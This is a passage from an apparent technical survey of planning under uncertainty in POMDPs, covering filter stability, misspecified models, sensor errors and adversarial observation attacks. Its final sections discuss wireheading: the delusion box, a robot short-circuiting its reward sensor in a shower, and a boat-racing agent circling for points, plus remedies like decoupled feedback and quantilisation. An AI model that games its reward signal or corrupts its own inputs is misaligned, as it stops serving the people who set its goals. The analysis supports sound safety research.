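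- The dynamics make the starting state irrelevant in the long run, and every observation is possible in every state. The moving tiger is an example, even if the agent's hearing is useless.
- Any two starting beliefs predict different probabilities for some sequence of observations. This covers the stationary tiger. With d states, d − 1 observations are enough to show the difference.
- Any difference that observations cannot reveal dies out by itself, and every observation is possible in every state. The first half of this condition is called *detectability*.

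Detectability alone does not guarantee recovery, although Golowich and colleagues describe it as necessary and sufficient. Kaijser's ring is detectable, but its filter never recovers, so the requirement that every observation be possible in every state cannot simply be dropped.

Probabilists already knew conditions of this kind. Mehta's contribution is a proof that works backwards from a final time T. For each state at time T, take the ratio of the correct probability to the wrong one. Then let y(x) be the average of this ratio over all futures that begin in state x. If μ is the correct starting belief and ν the wrong one, the average error at time T, measured by the chi-squared divergence (a relative of relative entropy), is exactly

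Σₓ (μ(x) − ν(x)) y(x).

The error therefore vanishes if y becomes the same for every starting state. The variance of the averaged ratio can only fall as we go back from time T. The amount by which it falls is the running cost in an optimal control problem, the *dual* of the filtering problem. Rudolf Kalman found this kind of duality for linear systems with Gaussian noise, and Mehta extends it to finite hidden Markov models. The calculation also gives rates of recovery, using a constant that can be computed by solving an eigenvalue problem.

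### Plans that preserve their own error

These results do not carry over directly to an agent that acts. Kara and Yüksel explain that an agent's choices may depend arbitrarily on the whole history, so the belief need not evolve as a Markov process. They call a filter *universally* stable only if it recovers under every policy. Many filters are not universally stable, because an agent can avoid the actions that would correct its belief.

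Suppose an agent runs a machine that is permanently either sound or fragile. At full speed, a sound machine earns 1 at every step, while a fragile one earns 1 or 0 with equal probability. At reduced speed, both kinds earn 0.8 per step, so the agent learns nothing about which kind it has. Nine machines in ten are sound, but the agent believes that only one in ten is. Its model is otherwise correct, and the discount factor is 0.95.

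The best way to experiment is to run at full speed until the first failure and then slow down permanently. This is worth 20 if the machine is sound and 15.43 if it is fragile. The agent starts with a belief of 0.1 that the machine is sound, so it values the experiment at 15.89, less than the 16 it expects from running at reduced speed. It therefore never tries full speed, and its belief stays at 0.1. With the correct starting belief, the experiment is worth 19.54, so the regret is 3.54.

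The agent has not made a planning error. Trying full speed would give it information, but under its belief the first step would lower expected earnings by 0.25. The break-even belief is 0.125. An agent that started at 0.13, which is 0.03 higher, would try full speed and, if the machine was sound, would be over 99% sure of it after ten steps, whereas this agent would never correct its error.

Golowich and colleagues' definition of observability rules this case out, because in their model the observation depends on the state and not on the action. It also rules out the ordinary Tiger problem, where the agent learns about the tiger's position only by listening.

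### When the model is wrong as well

If the transition or observation model is also wrong, the gap may not vanish. It settles at no more than e/(1 − r), as in the belief term of the loss bound. Here e is the most that one update can add to the gap, and r is the factor by which forgetting shrinks the gap at each update.

Suppose the tiger leaves the left door with probability 0.1 and the right door with probability 0.2, but the agent's model uses 0.1 for both. Without any sounds, the correct belief in the left door tends to 0.667 and the agent's to 0.5. Near those values, each prediction removes a fifth of the existing gap and adds an error of 0.033, so the gap stays at 0.033/0.2 = 0.167 whatever the starting belief was.

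Small errors build up more when the belief forgets slowly. An error of 0.001 per update can build up to 0.005 if r is 0.8, and to 0.1 if r is 0.99.

A designer can make the agent forget its starting belief faster by assuming more change than there is. If the agent that starts at 0.01 treats a stationary tiger as one that moves with probability 0.1, three sounds from the left raise its belief to 0.94 instead of 0.65. But no number of sounds from the left can raise it above 0.977. If the agent still waited for its belief to reach 0.983, as in the plan for a stationary tiger, it would listen forever.

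## Can learning repair the model when the truth is not among the hypotheses?

A Tiger agent that overestimates the accuracy of its hearing can correct the mistake from experience if it treats that accuracy as unknown and spreads its belief over the possible values. The hidden state then includes the unknown parts of the model, and the agent updates and plans as before. How well this works depends mainly on *realizability*, the assumption that the true world is among the hypotheses to which the agent gives positive probability.

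### Putting the model inside the belief

*Bayes-Adaptive POMDPs* (Ross, Chaib-draa and Pineau, 2007) introduced the standard version of this idea, and *A Bayesian Approach for Learning and Planning* (Ross, Pineau and colleagues, 2011) worked out its theory. For each state and action, the agent keeps a count of each possible outcome. An outcome's share of the total is its estimated probability, and the larger the total, the less one new observation changes the estimate. The counts define a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over the unknown probabilities.

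An agent that could see the state would add one to the right count after each step. In a POMDP, the agent doesn't know which count to raise because it doesn't know which state produced the observation. Ross and colleagues therefore make the counts part of the hidden state. Every possible sequence of states implies a set of counts, and the agent assigns a probability to each combination of current state and counts.

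In the Tiger experiment, the agent starts with counts of five correct sounds and three wrong ones for each door, so it expects an accuracy of 62.5%. Suppose it hears the tiger on the left twice. If the tiger is on the left, both sounds were correct, and their probability is 5/8 × 6/9. If the tiger is on the right, both were wrong, and their probability is 3/8 × 4/9. The belief that the tiger is on the left is therefore 0.714. An agent that knew its accuracy to be exactly 62.5% would reach 0.735. The learning agent is less sure because two sounds from the left might also mean its hearing is worse than it thought.

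The exact belief soon becomes too large to store. After t steps it can contain |S|^(t+1) combinations, where |S| is the number of states, so a ten-state problem can have 10¹¹ after ten steps. Ross and colleagues prove that the agent can stop counting at some limit and lose as little value as the designer likes, though the resulting finite problem may still be too large to solve. In practice they keep only a few combinations and plan a few steps ahead. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning in Factored POMDPs* (2018) describes an extension of *POMCP*, the planner that searches from sampled states, to this setting and reports promising results.

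In the Tiger experiment, with a true accuracy of 85%, keeping the two most probable combinations was enough for good results over 100 rounds. In a second test, a robot with 36 possible states had to learn how reliable its rock sensor was at different distances. After about 50 episodes, it did as well as a robot that knew the true model. With an overconfident prior that expected one wrong reading in 17, it needed about 80 episodes. The robot assumed from the start that the sensor's accuracy depended only on distance, which was true in the simulation. Methods of this kind typically take the reward function as known, as *Learning in POMDPs with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2018) points out.

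A Bayes-adaptive agent needs no separate rule for when to experiment, because its plan already weighs the value of learning against immediate reward. But the plan is optimal only on average over the agent's prior. *Better Optimism By Bayes* (2014) makes this point for agents that can observe the state, and adds that in the real world the plan can do no better than one made with full knowledge of the model.

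### What realizability guarantees

If the prior gives the true model a weight w, the probability that the agent assigns to any sequence of observations is at least w times the true probability. This limits the agent's prediction error, which is usually measured by K(P, Q), the relative entropy (or *Kullback-Leibler divergence*) between the true distribution P and the predicted distribution Q, computed with natural logarithms. It is zero when the prediction is exactly right, and infinite if Q rules out something that can happen. The expected sum of the divergences over all the agent's predictions is at most ln(1/w), however long the agent runs. If the prior weight on the truth is one in a million, this bound is 13.8. The agent's predictions must therefore become accurate in the long run.

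The bound covers only predictions about the actions the agent takes. The owner of the machine in the previous section had the true hypothesis in the prior and predicted every observation perfectly, but never tried full speed. Ross and colleagues likewise warn that a learned model may stay wrong in situations the agent's policy never reaches.

For low regret, an agent also has to explore enough. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Sublinear Regret for Learning POMDPs*, give an algorithm that does not know the transition or observation probabilities at the start. Its total regret after T steps, measured against the best policy for the true model, grows no faster than T^(2/3)·√(log T). Russo, Metelli and Restelli (2025), in *Achieving Õ(√T) Regret in Average-Reward POMDPs with Known Observation Models*, reduce this bound to √(T log T) for an agent that already knows its observation model.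 Regret per step tends to zero under both bounds, but for a million steps they give total regret of 10,000 and 1,000 respectively, leaving out constants and logarithms.

The benchmark matters as much as the rate. An earlier algorithm also achieved a rate of about √T, but only against the best policy without memory. Xiong and colleagues point out that the shortfall of such policies can grow in proportion to T.

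The assumptions behind these results are strong:

- Every state must be reachable from every other state in one step, whatever the agent does. This excludes a tiger that stays put, and it also excludes a machine that can break for good. An agent that can always recover from its experiments has far less to fear from ignorance.
- In Russo and colleagues' result, the observations must tell the states apart at every step, much as in the observability condition for filters.
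- Russo and colleagues also assume an oracle that returns the best policy for any model, although no efficient method for finding one exists in general.

Both results also assume that the world is a POMDP with a finite set of states and fixed probabilities. More data improves the estimates of those probabilities but doesn't correct a wrong assumption about the structure.

### When the truth is missing

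Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that when no hypothesis is true, the belief under Bayes' rule ends up confined to a set of hypotheses he called the asymptotic carrier, provided certain conditions hold. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, showed for a very general class of models that the belief concentrates near the hypotheses with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth.

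Suppose an agent considers two hypotheses about a fair coin, that it lands heads 40% or 80% of the time. The divergence from the truth is 0.020 for the 40% hypothesis and 0.223 for the 80% one. Each head halves the odds in favour of the 40% hypothesis and each tail triples them, so a head and a tail together multiply them by 1.5. If the agent starts at even odds and sees 50 heads in 100 tosses, the odds rise to about 600 million to one.

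Now someone offers the agent a ticket for 0.55 that pays 1 if the coin lands tails. The agent gives tails a probability of 0.6, so it buys and expects to gain 0.05. In fact it loses 0.05 on average. Before it had seen any tosses, it gave tails a probability of only 0.4 and would have refused the ticket. The data have made the agent more certain and its decision worse. This doesn't contradict Good's theorem, which guarantees only that the agent *expects* information to help.

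An agent that stayed 75% sure of the 40% hypothesis would have matched a fair coin's probabilities exactly. Bayes' rule moves the agent away from that mixture because updating concentrates belief on the single best hypothesis.

The best-fitting hypothesis may also lead to a worse plan than one that fits less well. Suppose the Tiger agent believes that its hearing is either 65% or 85% accurate, but it is really 75%. An engineer lets it calibrate its hearing with the tiger in view, and 750 of 1,000 sounds are correct. The odds are then about 41,000 to one in favour of 65%, so the agent walks away from every round and earns 0. If it had believed 85%, it would have waited for a lead of three and earned 0.50. Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how well a hypothesis predicts the sounds and does not depend on the agent's rewards.

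The belief may also never converge. Berk gives an example, and a fair coin shows how this can happen. If the agent's only hypotheses are that the coin lands heads 20% or 80% of the time, they are equally far from the truth. Each head multiplies the odds on 80% by four, and each tail divides them by four. After 10,000 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 80, so the agent favors one hypothesis at odds of about 10⁴⁸ to one. If the tosses continue long enough, the difference is certain to change sign, and the agent will become just as sure of the other hypothesis.

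### When actions choose the data

A coin lands the same way whatever the agent believes about it. In most planning problems the agent's beliefs determine its actions, which in turn determine the data it sees. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, describe where such a loop can come to rest. They weight the divergence for each action by how often the agent takes it:

K(σ, θ) = Σₓ σ(x) · K(Q(· | x), Q_θ(· | x)).

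Here σ(x) is the probability of action x, Q gives the true distribution of its consequences, and Q_θ gives their distribution under hypothesis θ. A *Berk-Nash equilibrium* is a policy that is optimal for some belief containing only hypotheses that minimise this weighted divergence. An action the agent never takes has weight zero, so the data do not constrain what the agent believes about it.

In Esponda and Pouzo's example, a monopolist can charge 2 or 10. Average sales are 34 at the low price and 2 at the high one, so the low price earns 68 and the high price 20. The monopolist believes that sales follow a straight line, a − b × price, with a between 33 and 40 and b between 3 and 3.5. The true values, a = 42 and b = 4, are both outside these ranges.

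If the monopolist always charges 2, the best-fitting line has a = 40 and b = 3. This line predicts sales of 10 at the high price and revenue of 100, so the monopolist raises the price. If it always charges 10, every line that fits the data makes the low price look better, so it cuts the price again. The monopolist therefore can't settle on either price. In the only equilibrium, it charges 2 with probability 35/36 and 10 with probability 1/36, and believes the two prices are equally good.

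That belief is wrong about sales at both prices, but it correctly predicts the monopolist's average revenue of 66.7, because the best-fitting slope is the one that makes predicted and actual revenue agree on average. A monopolist who checked only its average revenue would find nothing wrong, although it would earn 1.3 more per period by always charging the low price.

The monopolist keeps trying both prices, but experimentation does not remove its error because the truth is still outside its model. An agent with a false model may still act optimally. Esponda and Pouzo describe a taxpayer who wrongly thinks that the marginal tax rate is the same at every income. She learns the correct average marginal rate for her own level of effort, so she works the optimal amount. If she instead mistakes the average tax rate for the marginal one under a progressive tax, she works too much.

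Esponda and Pouzo prove that if behaviour converges, it converges to a Berk-Nash equilibrium, but it may not converge. Their 2021 paper *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes* extends the concept to agents whose actions also change the state. The weights then depend on how often the agent visits each state in the long run under its policy.

One response is to widen the list of hypotheses until it must contain the truth. Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI has a prior over all computable environments. Its main drawback, as Ross and colleagues mention, is that nobody can compute its inferences. Jan Leike and Hutter found another problem in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015). Suppose an agent receives a reward of 0.5 per step from a routine. It gives a probability of 0.6 to the hypothesis that any departure leads to zero reward forever, and 0.4 to the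 hypothesis that a departure leads to a reward of 1 forever. The expected reward from departing is 0.4 per step, so the agent stays with its routine. Like the owner of the machine, it never runs the experiment that would correct its belief, even if the second hypothesis is true.

Leike and Hutter showed that for any computable policy, there is a prior that makes AIXI follow that policy for as long as the policy's expected reward stays above a chosen minimum. Realizability holds because the prior gives the true environment a positive weight. They also showed that, over the class of all computable environments, every policy is admissible in the sense that no other policy beats it everywhere, so this kind of admissibility guarantees nothing about how well a policy performs.

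### Learning more slowly

When the set of hypotheses is large, Bayesian learning can fail to settle on the best one. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2017), Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen fitted regression models with different numbers of terms to simulated data. The models assumed equally strong noise at every data point, but some points were noisy and others had no noise. The set still contained a simple model with the right regression curve, but as the sample grew, the posterior moved to more and more complex models with worse and worse curves.

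One explanation is that an average of several bad hypotheses can predict better than any single hypothesis on the list. For example, averaging a hypothesis of 40% heads with one of 80% heads, suitably weighted, can match a fair coin. If the list includes enough complex hypotheses, the posterior can favour a group whose average predicts well even though each member predicts badly.

Their remedy is to raise the likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1 before multiplying it by the prior. This *tempering* reduces the weight of each observation. Their method chooses η by testing different values on the data. It scores each hypothesis in the posterior separately, so bad hypotheses count against a value of η even when the average prediction is good. In their simulations, this largely prevented the failure.

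A Tiger agent that assumes its hearing is 85% accurate when it is really 75% accurate could also use tempering. Setting η = 0.63 makes each sound triple its odds, as it should, and the agent's regret disappears as it did under policy transfer. But if its hearing really is 85% accurate, the same exponent lowers its value from 5.16 to 4.19. Choosing the exponent well therefore requires some evidence about how wrong the model is.

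Tempering cannot add a missing hypothesis. With η = ½, the agent with the fair coin still favors 40% heads by about 25,000 to one after seeing 50 heads in 100 tosses, and it still buys the ticket.

### Testing the model as the data arrive

Bayes' rule only compares the agent's hypotheses with each other. To find out whether all of them are bad, the agent has to compare its predictions with something outside that set, for example by betting against those predictions.

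The agent starts with a stake of 1. Before each observation, it records the model's prediction p and a rival prediction q. When o arrives, it multiplies the stake by q(o)/p(o). If the model is right, the expected multiplier is Σₒ p(o) · q(o)/p(o) = 1, so the stake does not grow on average. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that the probability that the stake *ever* reaches 20 is then at most 1/20. An agent that raises an alarm when the stake reaches 20 can therefore check after every observation, for as long as it likes, and raise a false alarm in at most 5% of runs.

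If the rival prediction is closer to the truth than the model's, the stake grows exponentially on average. For the agent that is sure of 40% heads, a rival prediction of 50% multiplies the stake by 1.25 after a head and by 0.83 after a tail. The stake takes about 150 tosses to reach 20, by which time the agent has lost about 7.5 on tickets. An agent that doesn't know which rival to use can divide its stake equally among 99 of them, from 1% to 99% heads. The alarm then sounds after at most about 380 tosses on average.

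The agent can test the accuracy of its hearing without seeing the tiger, by checking how often the first two sounds of a round agree. They agree 74.5% of the time if its hearing is 85% accurate, and 62.5% of the time if it is 75% accurate. If the model assumes 85% but the true accuracy is 75%, betting on agreement at the lower rate exposes the error after about 90 rounds. The test cannot distinguish 75% accuracy from 25% accuracy, because both produce agreement in 62.5% of rounds.

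### Finding out what has changed

An alarm shows that the model is wrong but not which part is wrong. *Planning Under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2026) proposes a way to locate the fault. It describes the state with several variables, each with its own transition rule, and represents a change in the world as an intervention on one or more of these rules. The agent then keeps a joint belief over the current state and the possible changes, and updates it by Bayes' rule.

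Suppose a delivery rover's motor moves it in 90% of attempts, and its camera correctly reports whether it moved 90% of the time. Then the camera starts reporting movement after only half of the attempts. Either the motor or the camera may have dropped to 50% reliability, and further attempts to move cannot show which, because both faults produce reports of movement at the same rate. The rover can tell them apart by standing still, since a working camera would then report movement 10% of the time and the faulty one 50% of the time. About six readings are enough to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favor of the correct explanation if the camera is at fault, and about eight if the motor is.

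Ceriscioli and Mohan prove that the value function remains piecewise linear and convex in the joint belief, so planners that store plans as vectors still apply in principle. But the agent must start with a set of possible changes. If the real change is not in that set, the truth is again missing from the hypotheses, which is the case Berk studied.

Even a complete set of hypotheses may not be enough for learning to repair the model. In one example, a coin that used to be fair now lands heads 75% of the time. Something may be turning half of the tails into heads, or it may be turning all of the tails into heads and half of the original heads into tails. Both changes give the same results now, but they can give different results later. If someone replaced the underlying coin with one that lands heads 90% of the time, the final results would be 95% heads under the first change and 55% under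 the second.

### Harm that no test can detect

Two different models can assign the same probability to each sequence of observations, whatever the agent does. Suppose a factory can run fast, earning 1 per step, or slowly, earning 0.8. The agent does not observe its rewards. It sees only a gauge of the output rate, whose readings depend only on the chosen speed. In one model, running fast is harmless. In the other, each fast step has a 1% chance of causing a chemical leak into the groundwater that lasts one step and does damage worth 500.

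Both models are POMDPs with the same states, actions and observation probabilities. Any given record of actions and readings has the same probability under both, so Bayes' rule never changes the odds between them. A test that raises the alarm in at most 5% of harmless factories will also raise it in at most 5% of leaking ones. Experimenting with the two speeds, using a larger computer or collecting a longer record doesn't help tell the models apart.

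The prior therefore decides what the agent does. An agent that gives the leaking model probability w values a fast step at 1 − 5w, and runs fast whenever w is below 0.04. If it starts at w = 0.03, it expects to earn 0.85 per step for as long as the factory runs. If the factory leaks, the agent actually averages −4 per step, and its regret is 4.8 per step.

Russo and colleagues' regret bound does not apply to this factory, because the gauge gives no information about whether there is a leak. They also define the reward as a function of the observation, so damage that no sensor detects would not count as regret.

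The difference between the two models can be less obvious. In *Toward Learning POMDPs Beyond Full-Rank Actions and State Observability*, Shaw, Manderson and colleagues (2026) construct two three-state POMDPs whose transition probabilities differ by less than 0.03 once the states are matched up. Every sequence of actions produces the same distribution of observations in both. Shaw and colleagues conclude that such data are enough for predicting observations, and for planning when the goal is defined by observations. They are not enough for setting a goal in terms of particular hidden states, such as avoiding a leak.

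A new sensor can distinguish between models that the existing sensors could not. If the factory had a groundwater monitor that detected every leak, about 300 fast steps without an alarm would reduce the odds on the leaking model by a factor of 20.

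## What happens when the sensors cannot be trusted?

The groundwater monitor that could tell the two factories apart was always accurate. Real sensors make errors, and the damage depends as much on the type of error as on its frequency. The Tiger agent's hearing can fail in four ways.

The sensor may be less accurate than the agent assumes, with errors that are independent of each other. If it is 75% accurate, the agent becomes confident too early, but each sound it hears is still more likely to be right than wrong, so its belief approaches the truth if it keeps listening.

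Its errors may repeat, so that more wrong sounds from the same side follow the first one. Further listening then corrects nothing.

The agent's hearing may drift or break. If it starts to report left and right at random, an agent following the lead-of-three plan listens nine times on average, picks the wrong door half the time and loses an average of 54 per round. An agent that estimates the accuracy of its hearing by counting correct readings is slow to notice the change. After 10,000 readings that were 85% accurate, another 1,000 random readings lower its estimate only to about 82%.

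Finally, someone may alter what the agent hears, or the agent may do so itself.

### When errors repeat

Suppose the room has an echo that depends on where the tiger lies down. Every listen in a round returns the same sound, and that sound is right in 85% of rounds. An engineer who checks the first sound of each round finds the 85% accuracy that the agent assumes. The total variation distance between the true and assumed probabilities of a single sound is zero, so a regret bound computed from that distance alone would wrongly imply no loss.

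The table shows what happens if the agent gets some free sounds and must then decide.

| Free sounds, all from one side | Agent's belief in that side | True probability | Agent's choice | Reward it expects | True average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.850 | 0.85 | Walk away | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.970 | 0.85 | Open a door | 6.68 | −6.5 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 0.85 | Open a door | 9.40 | −6.5 |

The second sound carries no penalty and adds no information, yet it lowers the agent's true value from 0 to −6.5. Good's theorem still holds for the value the agent expects. Before it hears anything, the agent values two penalty-free sounds at 4.975 and would accept a penalty of almost that much to hear them.

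In the ordinary round, each listen also has a penalty of 1. The agent hears three sounds from one side and opens the other door. Its average reward is 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 − 3 = −9.5, when it expected 5.16 and would have received 0 by walking away.

Even partly correlated errors can make a robot overconfident if it treats its readings as independent. If any two readings have correlation ρ, the average of n readings is only as precise as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. At ρ = 0.1, the average of a thousand readings is less precise than that of ten independent ones. A constant bias is the same in every reading, so averaging does not reduce it. Suppose a rangefinder has 10 centimetres of random noise and an unnoticed bias of 1 centimetre. After 100 readings, a robot that trusts it calculates a standard error of 1 centimetre, which is as large as the bias. After 10,000 readings,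 the bias is ten times the standard error, and the robot has practically ruled out the true distance.

The Tiger agent could detect the echo by betting against its model, as in the previous section. Under its model, the first three sounds agree in about 62% of rounds, but with the echo they always agree. A bet on agreement therefore multiplies the stake by 1.62 each round and reaches 20 in the seventh, by which time the agent has lost about 66. But someone has to think of betting on agreement, since three agreeing sounds in a single round are a favorable result under the model.

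### How much sensor error can a plan tolerate?

A designer often has a finished plan and only a vague idea of how wrong the sensor might be. Kraske and colleagues therefore ask for the largest sensor error at which the plan is still acceptable. They call this the *policy observation robustness problem*. Given a policy π, an assumed observation model O and a tolerable loss Δ, they look for the largest δ such that

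V(π; O) − V(π; O′) ≤ Δ

for every observation model O′ whose probabilities all lie within δ of those in O. Observations that are impossible under O have to stay impossible.

A larger δ admits every sensor that a smaller one admits, so the worst-case value cannot rise as δ grows. We can therefore search by bisection, repeatedly testing the midpoint of the remaining interval and keeping the half that contains the answer.

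Suppose the lead-of-three plan must never do worse than walking away in a single Tiger round. If the agent's hearing has a fixed error of at most δ, its worst-case accuracy is 0.85 − δ. The plan fails the requirement at δ = 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, passes at 0.0625 and 0.094, and fails at 0.109. The largest error it can tolerate is therefore between 0.094 and 0.109. A few more tests give 0.106, which corresponds to an accuracy of 74.4%.

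In general, the hard part is finding the worst sensor at each δ. Kraske and colleagues do this for errors that stay fixed and for errors that may depend on the history. If the policy is a finite-state controller, the worst history-dependent error needs to depend only on the controller's current node, and it can be found in polynomial time. They split each time step into a state change and an observation, because if the two were combined, the search could return probabilities that no real sensor could produce. Their largest problem had about 1.5 million combined states and took half an hour on a desktop computer.

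The results for near-optimal policies differ enormously from one problem to another:

| Loss allowed, as a share of the policy's value | Repeated Tiger | RockSample, 5 × 5 grid | Baby |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0031 | 0.141 | 0.027 |
| 25% | 0.0149 | 0.706 | 0.141 |
| 45% | 0.0260 | 1 | 0.262 |
| 85% | 0.0469 | 1 | 0.498 |

In the discounted Tiger problem, the value falls by 5% if the agent hears correctly 84.7% of the time instead of 85%, and by 85% if it hears correctly 80.3% of the time. The value is this sensitive because it is a small difference between large gains and large losses. In a single round of the lead-of-two plan, the drop to 80.3% raises the chance of opening the wrong door only from 3.0% to 5.7%, but cuts the plan's value from 3.99 to 0.84. An engineer would need about 13,000 test readings to measure the agent's accuracy with a standard error of 0.31 percentage points.

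In RockSample, where a rover looks for valuable rocks, even the worst possible sensor reduces the plan's value by at most 35%, presumably because the rover also earns a reward for leaving the area. In a cancer-screening example, the policy yields 98.5 quality-adjusted life years, and the loss is at most about 48, however inaccurate the test is. These maximum losses measure how much of a plan's value depends on the sensor.

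Kraske and colleagues also compare two policies for inspecting parts, half of which are faulty. One is designed for a machine that is 99% accurate, and the other for a machine that is 90.234% accurate. Each lets through about one faulty part in a hundred when used with the machine it was designed for, but the policy for the less accurate machine tolerates much more additional error.

Two simple rules show how this can happen. The first accepts a part after one passing measurement at 99% accuracy, and the second requires two passes at 90.234%. The first rule accepts 1% of faulty parts and the second accepts 0.95%. If both machines lose five percentage points of accuracy, the rates rise to 6% and 2.2%. The second rule's rates assume that measurement errors are independent. If its machine makes the same mistake every time it measures a given part, the second pass adds no information, and the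 rule accepts 9.8% of faulty parts even at the original accuracy.

We therefore learn little about repeated errors from a tolerance of this kind unless it is very large. In the room with the echo, the sound after a wrong one is wrong with probability 1 instead of 0.15. The set of sensors includes this case only if the error may depend on the history and δ is at least 0.85.

### An adversary in the channel

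If an adversary makes the first sound of every Tiger round come from the wrong side and leaves the others alone, the lead-of-three plan opens the wrong door in 3.1% of rounds, and its value falls from 5.16 to 0.13. An agent that knew this rule could locate the tiger with certainty from the first sound and would earn 9 per round, but the adversary would then stop reversing that sound. A fixed table of observation probabilities cannot describe an adversary who chooses the errors in response to the agent's plan.

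Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) modeled this problem formally in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. When the true state is s, an adversary shows the agent a state ν(s) chosen from a permitted set B(s) of similar states. The environment still transitions from s. The agent has no memory and acts only on its current observation.

For a fixed policy, finding the strongest adversary is an ordinary decision problem that can be solved with a Bellman equation. Finding the best policy is harder. In a three-state example, the adversary can make each state look like another, so the policy that is best without interference always chooses the wrong action and earns nothing. A policy that acts at random does better because the disguise cannot affect it. Zhang and colleagues prove that sometimes no memoryless policy is best from every starting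 state, because protecting the agent in one state exposes it in another.

They also bound the damage. Let D be the largest total variation distance between the policy's action probabilities at a true state and at any state that the adversary may show instead. The adversary can lower the policy's value by at most

2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · R · D,

where R is the largest reward in absolute value. At γ = 0.95 this is 762RD. No policy can lose more than 40R, so the bound is uninformative once D exceeds about 0.05.

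The bound suggests training the policy with a penalty for changing its action when the observation changes slightly. Zhang and colleagues report that this brought large improvements under strong attacks in ten simulated environments, where adding attacked observations to the training data had often made learning unstable or given little protection. In some environments the penalty helped even without an adversary. But these tests show resistance only to particular attacks, and the theorem compares a policy's value under attack only with that same policy's value without attack. A policy that ignores its observations has D = 0 and loses nothing to the adversary, but it may be nearly worthless even without one.

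*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) continued this work with a learned adversary. Both papers cover attacks that target a finished policy and do not change the true state of the world.

### The delusion box

An agent may also corrupt its own observations. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagine an agent modelled on AIXI that can rewrite its inputs in any way. They call this ability the *delusion box*, and compare agents that seek reward, a goal, accurate predictions or knowledge.

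According to the *delusion box* entry on LessWrong, an online forum, a reward-seeking agent's utility depends only on its inputs. If the agent can replace those inputs with signals that give the maximum reward, it will do so, whatever happens in the outside world.

A POMDP agent has a partial defence, because its reward depends on hidden states. If its model correctly describes the box, the agent treats the inputs inside as carrying no information about the world. Those inputs therefore leave its belief unchanged and give it no reason to enter. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* recommends this approach, in which utility depends on the agent's model of the environment. It acknowledges that this requires an accurate model, and argues that an agent without one has simpler ways to fail, just as someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself.

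An inaccurate model can still lead an agent to choose a deceptive sensor, even if the agent has no desire to be deceived. Suppose the agent in the Tiger problem can put on headphones and listen for a penalty of 0.5 instead of 1. The headphones play a recording of a tiger on the left, but the agent's model treats them as ordinary hearing with 85% accuracy. The agent chooses the headphones because the penalty is smaller, and expects a return of 7.28. After three sounds it opens the right-hand door, which hides the tiger half the time, and its average return is −46.5.

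### When the reward signal is corrupted

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents that see the state correctly but may misread the reward. Each state has a true reward, and a corruption function turns it into the reward the agent observes. In one example, a household robot learns that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the highest reading. In another, taken from a real case, a program playing a boat-racing game collected points by circling in a lagoon and never finished a race.

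Without some limit on the corruption, no agent can guarantee low regret. Suppose the robot's sensor reads 1 in the shower and 0.5 in the kitchen. In one world the shower is truly worth 0 and the kitchen 1, and in another the values are swapped. A suitable corruption function produces the same readings in both. A robot that spends a share x of its time in the shower and the rest in the kitchen has a regret of x per step in the first world and 1 − x in the second, so its regret is at least ½ in one of them. Everitt and colleagues prove more generally that the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half that of the worst policy.

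Treating readings as evidence about the true reward, instead of maximising them, does not always prevent high regret. Everitt and colleagues show this for a Bayesian agent with a prior over reward and corruption functions. They make its task easy by assuming that only a few states are corrupt, many states have high rewards, and the agent can reach any state and stay there. Its average regret can still be 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of states that might be corrupt. With 100 such states, that is 0.99 out of a possible 1.

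In the proof, the agent explores and then settles in the state it considers best. Its prior also includes a world that produces the same readings, but in which that state has the lowest true reward and the state that looked worst has the highest. Only two readings need to be wrong for this to happen. Even though the agent's prior includes the true world, no observation can identify it.

One remedy is to give the agent better evidence. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns a state's reward only while in that state, so if a shower reports a falsely high reward for itself, the agent gets no evidence against it. Everitt and colleagues propose *decoupled* feedback, in which the agent can also learn about a state from other states. Suppose at most q states give corrupt reports. If the agent can observe every state's reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q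 different states, where it can take the majority report, then it can learn all the true rewards and its regret per step tends to zero.

A person who evaluates the robot's behaviour while it is back in the laboratory could meet the first condition. Stories about human life, which the agent can read almost anywhere, could meet the second. Watching a person act often meets neither, because it mainly reveals the value of nearby states. In one example, an agent always misperceives a person's action in a certain state. The agent concludes that the person wants to be there, because that seems more likely than a faulty sensor, so it stays there forever.

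The vote works only because the number of corrupt reports is limited. If all the reports come from a supervisor with the same mistaken idea, counting them is no more informative than counting the echoes in the Tiger round.

The other remedy needs no extra evidence. A *quantilising* agent sets a threshold and picks at random among the states whose observed reward is above it. If 0.1% of states are corrupt and high rewards are as common as in the theorem above, the best threshold is 0.968. At least 3.2% of states lie above it, so the corrupt 0.1% make up at most 3.2% of the states the agent picks from. The agent therefore gets a true reward of at least 0.968 with probability at least 0.968, and its average regret is at most 0.063.

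Everitt and colleagues tested this on a grid of 25 tiles. One tile showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0. A few goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and the empty tiles had 0.1. The table gives average true rewards after a million steps. Q-learning is a standard method that estimates the value of each action from the rewards received. The last column gives the average expected from choosing uniformly among the high-scoring tiles.

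| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Quantilising agent at thresholds 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 | Uniform choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.38, 0.13, 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.59, 0.62, 0.50 | 0.60 |
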